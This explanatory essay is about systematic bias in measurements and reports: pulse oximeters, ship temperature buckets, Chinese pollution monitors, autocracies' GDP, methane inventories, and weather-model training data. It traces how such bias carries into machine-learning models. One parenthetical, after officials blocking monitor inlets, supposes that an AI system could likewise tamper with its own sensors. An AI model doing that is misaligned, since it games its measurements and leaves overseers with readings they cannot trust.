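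Developers can build such equations into a model's loss, but that alone doesn't correct a constant sensor error. *Learning-based State Reconstruction for a Scalar Hyperbolic PDE under noisy Lagrangian Sensing* (2020) describes a neural network that reconstructs a flow from moving sensors, trained with a penalty for violating the flow's equations. The network works well when the noise averages to zero. But when the noise has a constant offset, the true state no longer gives the lowest loss, because shifting the estimate slightly towards the faulty readings lowers the loss. The proposed remedy subtracts a separate correction term from the readings.

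### Instrument design: pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the device can use their ratio to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment made the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. The device's output then changes too little when oxygen falls.

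Bickler and colleagues first reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in dark-skinned volunteers, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues measured how often this happened in hospitals. They compared oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which look fairly safe, with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan Hospital, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of measurements from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that Sjoding and colleagues, like most others, pooled devices from many manufacturers, so their rates don't apply to any particular model.

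Later studies found the same pattern in other patients. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, oximeters read 4.3 points too high on average in Black children and 3.5 points too high in White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, which used records from US veterans' hospitals, found that Black patients' readings had larger systematic error and more random scatter.

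Most of this research used race as a proxy for skin colour, but Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with an instrument in 903 intensive care patients in England. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the device. All five devices read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so the higher readings on dark skin made the error worse for the sickest patients and sometimes reduced it for the others.

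A shift of a point or so matters because doctors and patients act on cutoffs. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms were rarer on dark skin. The shift has little effect on the industry's standard accuracy measure, which combines bias $b$ and scatter $\sigma$ as $\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2}$. With a scatter of 3 points, an extra bias of 1.5 points raises the measure only from 3.0 to 3.35. A developer who judged a prediction model by its total squared error could miss a bias against one group in the same way.

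It is less clear how much harm the misreadings cause. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence on clinical effects too limited for firm conclusions. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, applied causal methods to two large sets of hospital records and found that the discrepancy had minimal effect on how often patients were put on ventilators.

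But the error may affect diagnosis. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly falters during sleep. Clinics often count a disturbance only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. In two groups of participants, the share of airflow disturbances that met this test was about 20% lower in Black people than in White people. Scoring by heart rate, with a monitor that doesn't share the oximeter's fault, showed no comparable gap. This suggests that the oxygen-based scoring caused the difference.

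A model trained on oximeter readings learns their bias. If its inputs reveal skin colour, even indirectly, it can learn a separate offset for each group. Otherwise, it learns the average offset and applies it to everyone. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that predicts oxygen saturation from breathing. The oximeter readings it was trained to match were higher on average for Black subjects than for White subjects, but its predictions differed less between the two groups. This fits the derivation above, but the predictions could still be wrong, because a model trained on readings that were all at least 1 point too high would also predict at least 1 point too high.

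Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' pulse oximeter readings would not correct the error either. In the hospital data behind *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022), readings were on average 2.60 points too high for Black patients and 1.71 points too high for patients overall, but the gap between Black and White patients widened as the readings fell. Skin tone also varies widely within any racial group. Subtracting a fixed amount would not reduce the extra scatter either.

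The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page lists draft guidance from January 2025 that will replace the 2013 version once it is final. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to test devices on at least 150 people with a spread of skin tones, MedTech Dive reported, up from ten people, at least two of them with dark skin, in the 2013 guidance. Many manufacturers may not have followed even the 2013 guidance. Sleep Review cites an analysis in which only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour. In October 2026 the FDA put the final version among its second-tier priorities for the coming year, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). Martin and colleagues think the draft is too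 lenient because it would accept a difference of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones, which is about the largest they found.

### Procedure: buckets and ocean temperatures

An accurate thermometer can still give biased readings if the way people use it changes the temperature it measures. Before the Second World War, sailors usually measured sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. Evaporation cooled the water on deck, so the readings tended to be too low. The size of the error depended on the bucket. Many crews switched from wooden buckets to canvas ones, which insulate less well, but the surviving records often omit the date of the switch.

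Climate researchers have long corrected for errors in ocean temperatures measured from buckets of seawater. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, argue that the corrections are too small for about 1900 to 1930. They trained a statistical model on climate simulations to estimate the average global temperature from whichever areas had data in a given month, then ran it separately on land and ocean readings. The two estimates agreed closely in every other period, but from 1900 to 1930 the ocean-based one was about 0.26 °C colder.

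Several other comparisons suggest that the gap comes from the ocean readings. The gap is well outside the range that 602 climate simulations produced, and physical theory closely links warming on land to warming at sea. Thermometers on coasts disagree with the sea temperatures beside them. Natural records such as corals show no comparable worldwide cooling at the time.

The likely cause is a change in which countries' ships supplied the readings. US instructions told observers to keep the thermometer in the sample on deck for at least three minutes, which gave the water time to cool. In data from the same period, US readings are consistently more than 1 °C below the 1991–2020 average, while British readings are closer to 0.5 °C below it. The standard corrections vary smoothly over the whole globe, so they can't account for rapid changes in the mix of national fleets.

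Sippel and colleagues think a leftover cold bias of a few tenths of a degree probably explains part of the gap. Night-time air temperatures from ships also show a cold spell, though it ends around 1915. Correcting the bias would reduce the estimated warming of the early twentieth century but would not change estimates of total warming since the mid-nineteenth century.

Machine learning did not remove the cold bias. Sippel and colleagues added estimates of known measurement errors to their training simulations so that their model would give less weight to unreliable areas, but this couldn't remove an error that the estimates had missed. A separate machine-learning method that fills gaps in temperature maps also gave a result 0.20 °C colder from ocean data than from land data.

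Ship records also contain an intermediate kind of error. One crew's thermometer may run warm and another's cold, so these offsets are systematic within a ship but vary from ship to ship. If $m$ ships each take $k$ readings, the typical squared error of the overall average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk},$$

where $b$ is the error that all ships share, $\tau$ is the typical size of a single ship's own offset, and $\sigma$ is the noise in one reading. Suppose $b$ is 0.3 °C and the other two are 1 °C. With 100 readings from each of 100 ships, the noise contributes only 0.01 °C, the ships' own offsets 0.1 °C, and the shared error the full 0.3 °C. Ten thousand readings from a single ship would cut the noise just as much but leave that ship's offset at 1 °C. The number of independent instruments can therefore matter much more than the number of readings.

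### Placement: where nobody measures

Even perfect readings can misrepresent a region if they come from the wrong places. If a region is half valley, at 18 °C, and half mountain, at 10 °C, nine weather stations in the valley and one on the mountain will give an average of 17.2 °C, although the true average is 14 °C. Adding more valley stations would increase the error. A model that is given each station's altitude can correct for this if it has enough mountain readings to learn from, but without any, its estimates for the mountain would be guesses.

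Early weather records have large gaps of this kind. In June 1895, the land dataset that Sippel and colleagues used had values for only 296 cells of its global grid. Tropical areas are especially informative about the global average, but few early readings come from there. Their method learned from simulations how the missing areas tend to vary with the measured ones, which reduced the error in early estimates by about 15% to 25% compared with traditional ways of filling gaps. However, any fault that the simulations share could enter the estimates.

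Volunteers' wildlife records have a similar problem, because birdwatchers choose where to go. Suppose a bird is equally common in a city park and a remote marsh, and a visitor to either has a 10% chance of seeing it. If volunteers make 900 visits to the park and 100 to the marsh, they will report about 90 sightings in the park and 10 in the marsh. A model trained only on sightings would estimate that the bird is nine times as common in the park. Dividing sightings by visits corrects this only if volunteers also record the visits on which they didn't see the bird. It can't help with a marsh that nobody visits.

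### Ground truth as a human construction

Machine-learning researchers train and test models against reference values that they treat as correct and call *ground truth*. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction, even one that comes straight from sensors. Someone has to choose the instrument, where to put it, how often it records and which categories to use, and may base those choices on cost or convenience. Other choices would have produced a different ground truth for the same problem.

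One example is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. It included a crater only if there were images of the spot from before and after the impact. The catalogue could therefore omit a new crater because no spacecraft had photographed the area earlier.

Barrett and colleagues trained a model to sort the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. When they regrouped the same pixels into five broader types, a newly trained model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that neither version is right until someone specifies its use. A team choosing a rover's landing site, for example, would need to know which distinctions matter for safety.

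Accuracy figures are comparable only when the models perform the same task, so the second model's higher score doesn't mean that it had learned more about Mars. Merging categories makes a task easier, since confusing two kinds of sand stops counting as a mistake once both are labeled "sand". It also throws away information that a mission might need.

Constructed data can still differ greatly in accuracy, so the argument doesn't imply that sensor data are no closer to the truth than anything else people produce. People chose to define oxygen saturation as a percentage of haemoglobin, and they designed both the fingertip device and the laboratory machine that analyses arterial blood. Once they have settled on that definition, however, the fingertip reading can be several points further from the right answer than the laboratory reading for the same patient. Högberg and colleagues don't deny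 this. They want developers to document their choices and test models against several ground truths so that users know where a model is reliable.

They are also right to object to the idea that more data will solve the problem, because more data doesn't remove systematic error. Calibration can correct a thermometer, but someone still has to decide what counts as a fresh crater. Such decisions matter even more when the target is itself a human judgement, and some are hard to undo. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset of mushrooms whose makers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. The dataset doesn't record which species those were, so a model trained on it learns to label both groups as poisonous.

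## Where people's reports and instruments disagree

When people report a quantity that instruments also measure, the gap between the two records indicates how much human error a model could avoid by learning from measurements. The gap is close to the reporting error only if the instrument's own systematic error is small. In several of the best-known comparisons, researchers also needed reported figures to interpret the readings, so the "measured" values may include some of the reporting error.

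### Air pollution in Chinese cities

The cleanest comparison comes from China, where local officials used to report air pollution to the central government. The 2025 paper *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* explains that the automatic monitors announced in 2012 send their readings to the central government and the public in real time, so local officials can no longer choose which days to report.

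Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, treated the switch as a natural experiment. They used news reports to find when each of 123 cities automated its monitoring, then compared reported pollution just before and just after that date at 654 stations. There is no reason to expect actual pollution to change suddenly on the day a monitor goes online, so a jump should come from the reporting. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average rise as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the average level after automation.

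The estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities, and in 33 of them it was statistically significant on its own. Greenstone and colleagues reported in an earlier working paper that underreporting was greater in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air. New equipment may explain some of the jump, since automation changed both the instruments and who controlled the numbers. But it's hard to see why new equipment alone would produce larger jumps in poorer cities.

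If the whole 35% came from underreporting, the old figures were about $1/1.35 = 74\%$ of the true level. A model trained on them would predict 74 micrograms when the true level was 100, however many years of data it had. It would also underestimate the difference between clean and dirty cities, because the dirtiest ones underreported the most. A model trained on records from both periods could learn a false jump in pollution on the day each city automated its monitoring.

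Automation stopped officials from editing the numbers, but they could still reach the monitors. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the air inlets of monitoring stations, and a court later jailed them. In the city of Linfen, officials had people block inlets and spray water around the stations about a hundred times in 2017 and 2018. The monitors still measured the air that reached them, but that air was cleaner than what residents breathed. (An AI system that could act on its own sensors would have the same option.)

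Operators can also bias a record by switching a monitor off, a practice that *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* investigates. The effect on a model depends on when they switch it off. Suppose the model predicts pollution from the weather forecast. If operators switch the monitor off on a random half of the days when the forecast is bad, the model has fewer examples of bad forecasts, but the remaining readings still have the right average for each forecast. If they instead switch it off when the air is actually dirty, those averages are too low, and the model learns to predict too little pollution.

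### Economic growth and night-time lights

Satellites record how brightly a country is lit at night. This light tends to increase with economic activity, although no instrument measures economic output itself. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Luis Martinez's research describes night-time light as largely immune to manipulation. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses it to check whether autocracies exaggerate their growth.

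The test compares how much growth democracies and autocracies report for the same increase in light. Suppose true growth is $\beta$ times the growth in light everywhere, democracies report it accurately, and autocracies multiply it by $1 + \theta$. The slope relating reported growth to growth in light is then $\beta$ in democracies and $(1+\theta)\beta$ in autocracies, so dividing the autocracies' slope by the democracies' gives $1+\theta$. Martinez estimated $\theta$ at about 0.35, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report about 5.4%.

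This method assumes that growth produces the same amount of light under both kinds of government. If autocracies tend to have industries that need less lighting, part of the 35% is real growth. Martinez accounted for many differences between countries and still found the gap, which was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said the inflated figures are concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies avoid inflating trade figures, which other parties can check. Differences in lighting wouldn't easily explain that pattern.

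The light is measured, but $\beta$ comes from official growth figures, so the method can detect only the difference in exaggeration between democracies and autocracies. If democracies also exaggerated their growth by 10%, autocracies would be exaggerating by about 49%, since $1.35 \times 1.10 = 1.485$, and the method would still give 35%.

Economists also use lights to improve growth estimates. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) presents a method of combining lights with official figures for countries with poor national accounts. Combining them reduces random error but removes only part of a consistent exaggeration. If true growth is 4%, the official figure is 5.4% and the lights correctly indicate 4%, an equally weighted average is 4.7%, which keeps half of the exaggeration.

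A model trained to predict official growth figures from night-time lights and the type of government would learn to add about a third to its growth predictions for autocracies, because doing so lowers its loss.

### Methane from oil and gas

Oil and gas companies often estimate their methane emissions instead of measuring them. They multiply the number of wells, valves and other parts by an *emission factor*, a standard figure for how much each kind of equipment leaks. Suppose 1,000 sites each leak 1 kilogram an hour in normal use, and faults at ten of them release another 200 kilograms an hour each. The true total is 3,000 kilograms an hour, but an estimate using factors based on normal use would be 1,000.

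*Using Measurement-Informed Inventory to Assess Emissions in the Denver-Julesburg Basin* notes that companies' annual inventories probably leave out such failures. Anna Hodshire, a researcher at Colorado State University, told Capital & Main that operators aren't necessarily trying to get away with anything, since an inventory contains only what they put into it.

Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024) combined nearly a million site measurements from 15 campaigns in six US regions in *US oil and gas system emissions*, the largest aircraft comparison. They estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced escaped as methane, compared with 1.01% in figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the New England News Collaborative (2024). But in the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado, their estimates were similar to or lower than the EPA's, Technology Networks reported.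 These figures were published before Sherwin and colleagues issued a correction with new data and code.

Newer surveys also found large gaps. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) reports flights of an instrument called MethaneAIR over regions that account for 70% of US onshore production. It estimates oil and gas methane emissions at about 8 million tonnes a year, roughly five times the EPA's estimate. Its loss rate, 1.6% of gas production, is lower than the earlier study's 2.95%. Dividing 1.6% by five gives an official rate of about 0.3%, compared with 1.01% in the earlier study, so the two studies must be using different official baselines. A ratio such as "five times higher" therefore depends on the choice of regions, years and official figures as well as on the measurements.

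A related satellite, MethaneSAT, collected data from 2024 until mid-2025. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) found total emissions two to five times the EPA's figures in three US regions. In part of Turkmenistan, it estimated 188 tonnes an hour, while two global inventories gave 33 and 22. In Iran, however, its estimates were close to one of those inventories or below it. The mission's own summary of 45 regions, *First look system wide view*, puts oil and gas emissions 50% above the inventories overall. They were three times the inventory figures in basins where gas supplies at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30% below them in the others. Errors in both directions suggest that the emission factors fit some places badly, and mean that no single multiplier would correct the inventories.

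*Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' public reports of their greenhouse gas emissions with satellite observations of their facilities. Among companies that under-reported, observed emissions were more than three times those reported. Because this figure excludes all other companies, it can't show how much companies under-report on average.

Aircraft and satellite readings have their own errors, and researchers have to make many assumptions to turn them into annual totals. In *Colorado Ongoing Basin Emissions (COBE)* (Brown, Moy and colleagues, 2025), two teams analysed measurements from the same aerial campaign. One simulated the equipment at each kind of site, including its failures. The other combined the measured emission rates with a statistical estimate of the leaks too small for the aircraft to detect. The table gives each team's estimate divided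 by the emissions that operators reported.

| Area | Equipment simulation | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| All of Colorado | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Denver-Julesburg basin | 1.66 | 3.09 |
| Piceance basin | 0.99 | 2.44 |
| Rest of the state | 1.29 | 1.83 |

In the Piceance basin, one analysis suggests that operators reported almost exactly the right amount, while the other suggests that they missed more than half. Small leaks probably matter a lot here, because 68% of emissions in the simulation came from sources emitting less than 5 kilograms an hour. The simulation also took its maintenance emissions from operators' reports. Both teams compared flights from 2024 with an inventory from 2022, the latest available.

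Timing is a further problem because each MethaneAIR flight covered its area in about two hours, while inventories give yearly totals. Some plumes may come from maintenance that companies already report. *Unaddressed uncertainties when scaling regional aircraft emissions surveys to basin emission estimates* (2024) used operators' records of 5,910 maintenance events over six weeks in the Denver-Julesburg basin to find out how many do. If crews vent gas mainly by day, when the aircraft fly, treating the plumes as constant would overstate the annual total.

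Random errors can also add up instead of cancelling. Williams and colleagues estimated methane emissions from measurements of methane in the air, using wind data and a rule that no place can have negative emissions. If wind errors would shift the estimates for two areas with no emissions by +3 and −3, the rule turns the −3 into zero, and the average becomes 1.5 instead of 0. Williams and colleagues expect this effect to contribute less than 15% of emissions, and their method would assign most of that contribution to agriculture.

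Finally, the satellite measures methane from every source at once, so it can't tell gas wells from cattle. Williams and colleagues divided each total using existing inventories, supplemented by large sources that other instruments had detected. In simplified form,

$$e_i = E \times \frac{p_i}{P},$$

where $E$ is the measured total, $p_i$ is the earlier estimate for one sector, and $P$ is the earlier estimate for all sectors. Suppose wells really emit 80 tonnes an hour and cattle 20, but the inventories list 20 for each. The satellite correctly measures 100, and the formula assigns 50 to each. The total is independent of the inventories, but the figure for oil and gas is not.

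A model trained to predict companies' inventories from their equipment would probably score very well, because it would only have to learn the multiplication used to calculate them. Finding the leaks that the inventories omit would require independent measurements, since inventories withheld from training would omit them too. *Assessing OGMP 2.0-reported asset-level methane emissions using independent atmospheric measurements* (Stavropoulou, Lorente and colleagues, 2026) compares such measurements with companies' own reports for one US region, the Greater Green River Basin.

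### Fishing vessels that don't broadcast

Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), and researchers use these signals to map fishing. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) compared the signals with satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. Neural networks found and classified the vessels in radar and optical images (Mongabay, *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing*, 2024). Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity.

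The missing boats were concentrated around Africa and South and Southeast Asia. ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* reports that public data suggested Asia and Europe had similar numbers of fishing vessels, but satellite images showed far more in Asia. A model trained only on AIS signals would learn the false pattern. Multiplying its predictions by four would roughly correct the world total but not the distribution between regions. For example, if two regions each have 100 tracked boats, but 90% of boats are tracked in one and 10% in the other, the true numbers are about 111 and 1,000.

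This gap reflects missing records more than false statements, since many fishing boats have no legal duty to broadcast. The satellite count also depends partly on the broadcasts. Radar shows a ship as a bright spot without revealing what it is doing, and the network learned to recognise fishing boats partly from vessels identified by their AIS broadcasts. If boats that don't broadcast look different, the network may misclassify them. The satellites also miss some fishing because small boats are hard to see from space.

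### Exercise and other self-reports

People greatly overestimate how much they exercise. Tucker, Welk and Beyler (2011) compared answers to a US health survey with readings from accelerometers, motion sensors that participants wore at the hip. About 60% of adults met the national exercise guidelines based on their survey answers, but under 10% did based on the sensor readings.

The sensors probably exaggerate the gap. A hip-worn accelerometer barely registers cycling or lifting weights, and participants took it off to swim. The percentage also depends on how much movement researchers count as moderate exercise. The guidelines are based largely on studies that asked people how much they exercised. If people in those studies overstated their activity in the same way, people may need less measured exercise than the official target to get the same health benefit.

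A model trained on the survey answers would predict what people say about their exercise. This can be hard to notice if its inputs are also self-reports. Suppose $s$ is a person's true exercise, $t$ is their true mood, and both answers contain the same tendency $u$ to give a good impression. If $u$ is unrelated to $s$ and $t$, the covariance between the two answers is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s+u,\,t+u) = \mathrm{Cov}(s,t) + \mathrm{Var}(u).$$

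The model can therefore predict one answer from the other even if exercise and mood are unrelated. It would also pass a test on new people who filled in the same questionnaire. Measuring exercise with an accelerometer removes the shared term.

In *Lesser of Two Evils*, Fairbairn and Bosch argue for automated measures in psychology. They cite evidence that misreporting on sensitive topics such as drug use can reach 50%, and they expect the errors of automated measures to be random more often than those of self-reports. Pulse oximeters show that automated measures can also have systematic errors. Fairbairn and Bosch also warn that developers often train automated measures on human reports. An app trained to recognise exercise from people's activity diaries may count a stroll as a workout if the diaries do.

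### Violence in the news

Datasets of armed conflict often come from news reports, which are more likely to cover an attack if someone nearby can call a journalist. Nils Weidmann's 2016 study, *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, compared news-based records of violence in Afghanistan with records kept by the US military. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear in the news. Other researchers had used news-based data to argue that mobile phones increase violence, and Weidmann found that uneven reporting could explain part of the apparent effect.

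Suppose two districts each have 100 attacks a year, and journalists learn of 60 in the one with phone coverage and 30 in the other. A model trained on the news would predict twice as many attacks where there is phone coverage. More years of news would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting the error. One check is to repeat the analysis with only the deadliest attacks, which reporters are likely to hear about with or without phone coverage. For the same reason, news-based data may miss a smaller share of deaths than of attacks.

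Soldiers wrote the military records, so the records are not instrument readings. The soldiers mostly reported events that involved their own forces or allies, and they may have missed violence elsewhere or played down civilian deaths. Because they had their own radios, comparing their records with news coverage can show that the coverage depends on phones, but it can't give the true number of people killed.

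## Weather forecasting with and without physics-model data

Weather forecasting is the best-developed test of training a model on observations alone, though the alternative is data produced partly by a physics model rather than text. Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, which combines past observations with a physics model. People wrote the physics model's equations and chose its simplifications, so its errors tend to recur in the same situations. A few newer AI models learn directly from the readings of satellites, balloons and weather stations. Comparing the two kinds shows what an AI model gains or loses by avoiding data already processed with a model that people designed.

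### How forecasters estimate the current weather

A forecast has to start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere, which no instrument provides. Rivera (2026) notes in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* that a station measures the temperature two metres above the ground, a weather balloon gives a vertical profile, and a satellite records radiation at certain wavelengths. *Data assimilation* turns these scattered readings into a complete estimate, called an *analysis*.

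The procedure begins with a forecast. The physics model runs forward from the previous analysis and gives a value for every grid point, including those without instruments. A program then calculates what each instrument would have read if this forecast were right. That is easy for a thermometer, but for a satellite it means working out how much radiation the forecast atmosphere would emit. Finally, the program moves the forecast towards the actual readings. For a single temperature, with a forecast $f$ and a reading $y$, the analysis is

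$$a = f + K(y - f), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_y^2},$$

where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are the typical errors of the forecast and the reading. If the forecast is 20 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 degrees reads 23, then $K$ is 0.2 and the analysis is 20.6 degrees. The analysis becomes the starting point of the next forecast, and the cycle repeats.

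The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a more elaborate version called 4D-Var, which fits all the readings from a period of several hours at once. In simplified form, it looks for the starting state $x$ that minimises

$$J(x) = \frac{(x - f)^2}{\sigma_f^2} + \sum_t \frac{\big(y_t - H(M_t(x))\big)^2}{\sigma_y^2}.$$

Here $M_t$ runs the physics model from the start of the period to time $t$, and $H$ converts the result into what the instrument would read. A good starting state is close to the earlier forecast and leads to weather that matches the readings. Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) report in *GraphDOP* that ECMWF's system takes in more than 20 million observations every 12 hours.

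The physics model therefore affects the analysis even where instruments are plentiful. According to *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025), the model keeps quantities such as wind and pressure consistent with each other and carries information from the time of a reading to other times. A weather centre makes a reanalysis by repeating the whole procedure for past decades. The most widely used reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5.

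### How the physics model's errors reach the training data

Suppose the physics model's forecasts for some valley are too cold by 2 degrees on average, and the thermometer there has no systematic error. With a forecast bias of $b$, the average analysis is

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = s + (1 - K)\,b,$$

where $s$ is the true temperature. If $K$ is 0.2, the analysis is 1.6 degrees too cold on average. In a neighbouring valley without instruments, $K$ is effectively zero and the full 2 degrees remain. A model trained on such analyses would learn both errors.

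Antarctica may provide a real example. In a preliminary evaluation, Guk (2026, *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations*) found that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on ERA5, closely matched ERA5's wind speeds at those stations. However, ERA5's wind speeds differed substantially from the stations' readings. A test that scored GraphCast against ERA5 would have rated its wind speeds there as accurate.

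A reanalysis also leaves out much of what instruments recorded. ERA5's assimilation used less than 5% of the available observations, according to *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, a set of ECMWF slides by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026). Many satellite readings are hard to use because the assimilation system has to calculate what they should be from the physics model's clouds or land surface, which may be wrong. Alexe and colleagues note that for decades most assimilation systems rejected readings affected by cloud.

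Even so, models trained on reanalysis often beat the physics model that helped produce their training data. ECMWF reports that its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in operation since February 2025, outperforms its physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), for most upper-air and surface quantities. This is possible because the AI model learns to predict later analyses, which have been corrected with new observations. If the IFS moves storms too slowly in a five-day forecast, the analysis for the fifth day still shows them close to their true positions, so a model trained on such analyses can learn the right speed. The AI model is most likely to inherit errors that the observations didn't correct.

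Surface wind forecasts may contain some of these errors. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, a 2026 comparison, counted the weather stations where each system's forecasts were significantly better. For wind speed, the IFS was ahead of AIFS in all three regions studied and at every lead time up to 15 days. When statistical methods corrected both sets of forecasts using past station readings, AIFS moved ahead in the tropics, so some of its error there was probably systematic. ERA5's coarse grid could have caused that error as easily as a fault in the physics.

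### ObsCast: a regional model without physics-model data

Microsoft's ObsCast, released in May 2026, is trained and run without physics-model data. It uses two neural networks, described in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). An analysis model estimates conditions between weather stations to produce maps, and a forecast model learns to predict these maps up to 18 hours ahead. Both cover only near-ground conditions over land, such as temperature, wind, humidity and rain.

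The analysis model estimates the weather in one grid cell at a time, each about 5 kilometres across. It uses satellite images and station readings from the surrounding 25 by 25 cells, covering the hour being estimated and the hours before and after it. A separate version for rain also uses radar. During training, a program picks a cell that contains a station, hides that station's reading and has the model estimate it from the surrounding data. The loss applies only where a station exists. The trained model can make the same estimate for every other cell, and Zhao and colleagues used it to map each hour of several years.

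Those maps then served as the labels for the forecast model. Its inputs are the previous six hours of observations, including balloon soundings and satellite measurements of temperature and humidity high in the atmosphere, both from a much wider area. The model predicts six hours at a time and continues from its own output, so three steps reach 18 hours. It also passes 36 extra, unlabeled maps from one stage to the next. During training, it can learn to use these to store anything that improves the forecast, such as winds higher up.

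Zhao and colleagues trained the US version on data from 2018 to 2022 and tested it on the first three days of each month in 2023. They also kept about 800 randomly chosen stations out of training. For comparison, they used the Real-Time Mesoscale Analysis (RTMA), an hourly map from the US weather agency NOAA that is designed to fit station readings closely. The table shows how much lower the analysis model's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was than RTMA's.

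| Quantity | Stations used in training | Held-out stations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| Dew point | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Wind speed | 31.8% | 17.5% |
| Specific humidity | 34.5% | 31.5% |

The held-out column is the fairer test, and it shows smaller gains for every quantity. The figure for specific humidity is oddly different from the one for dew point, since both express how much water vapour the air contains. Errors in specific humidity are larger in warm, moist air, which may explain some of the difference. RTMA's humidity values may also have a problem that its dew points don't share.

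The test mostly measures how well the model fills small gaps between stations. The United States had between 16,000 and 23,000 temperature stations in these years, roughly one for every 350 to 500 square kilometres, so a randomly chosen station usually has others nearby. The test is less informative about a mountain range with no stations. The stations supply both the labels and the test values, so the test can't detect an error that many thermometers share.

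The main comparison for ObsCast's forecasts was NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), an hourly-updated physics model with a 3-kilometre grid. Measured against station readings, ObsCast had lower errors than HRRR for most quantities and lead times up to 18 hours, including at the held-out stations. Its advantage shrank at longer lead times, and beyond 14 hours its temperature forecasts were slightly worse than HRRR's.

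ObsCast also did substantially worse than HRRR along the northern border at longer lead times. Weather enters the United States from Canada, and ObsCast receives no continuing forecast of conditions outside its region. ObsCast also had higher wind errors than HRRR in the central states. HRRR did worse in the west and east, which Zhao and colleagues link to its known tendency to forecast stronger winds than stations measure.

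ObsCast forecast rain more accurately for the first four to eight hours, after which its advantage narrowed. Rain depends heavily on how moisture and temperature change with height, which ObsCast's inputs only partly describe. The pattern was similar in Europe, where the comparison was with global physics models that use coarser grids. ObsCast was more accurate for most of the 18 hours but slightly less accurate than ECMWF's model on temperature and dew point at the end. Its advantage in moderate rain was brief, probably because few European stations in the dataset report rainfall.

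In the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of the training data, Zhao and colleagues retrained the same forecast model with RTMA's maps as labels instead of ObsCast's own, and changed nothing else. The version trained on ObsCast's labels made much smaller errors for wind and specific humidity throughout the 18 hours, but did about the same for dew point and slightly worse for temperature. ObsCast's labels, which are built only from readings, helped most for the variables on which RTMA had disagreed most with the stations.

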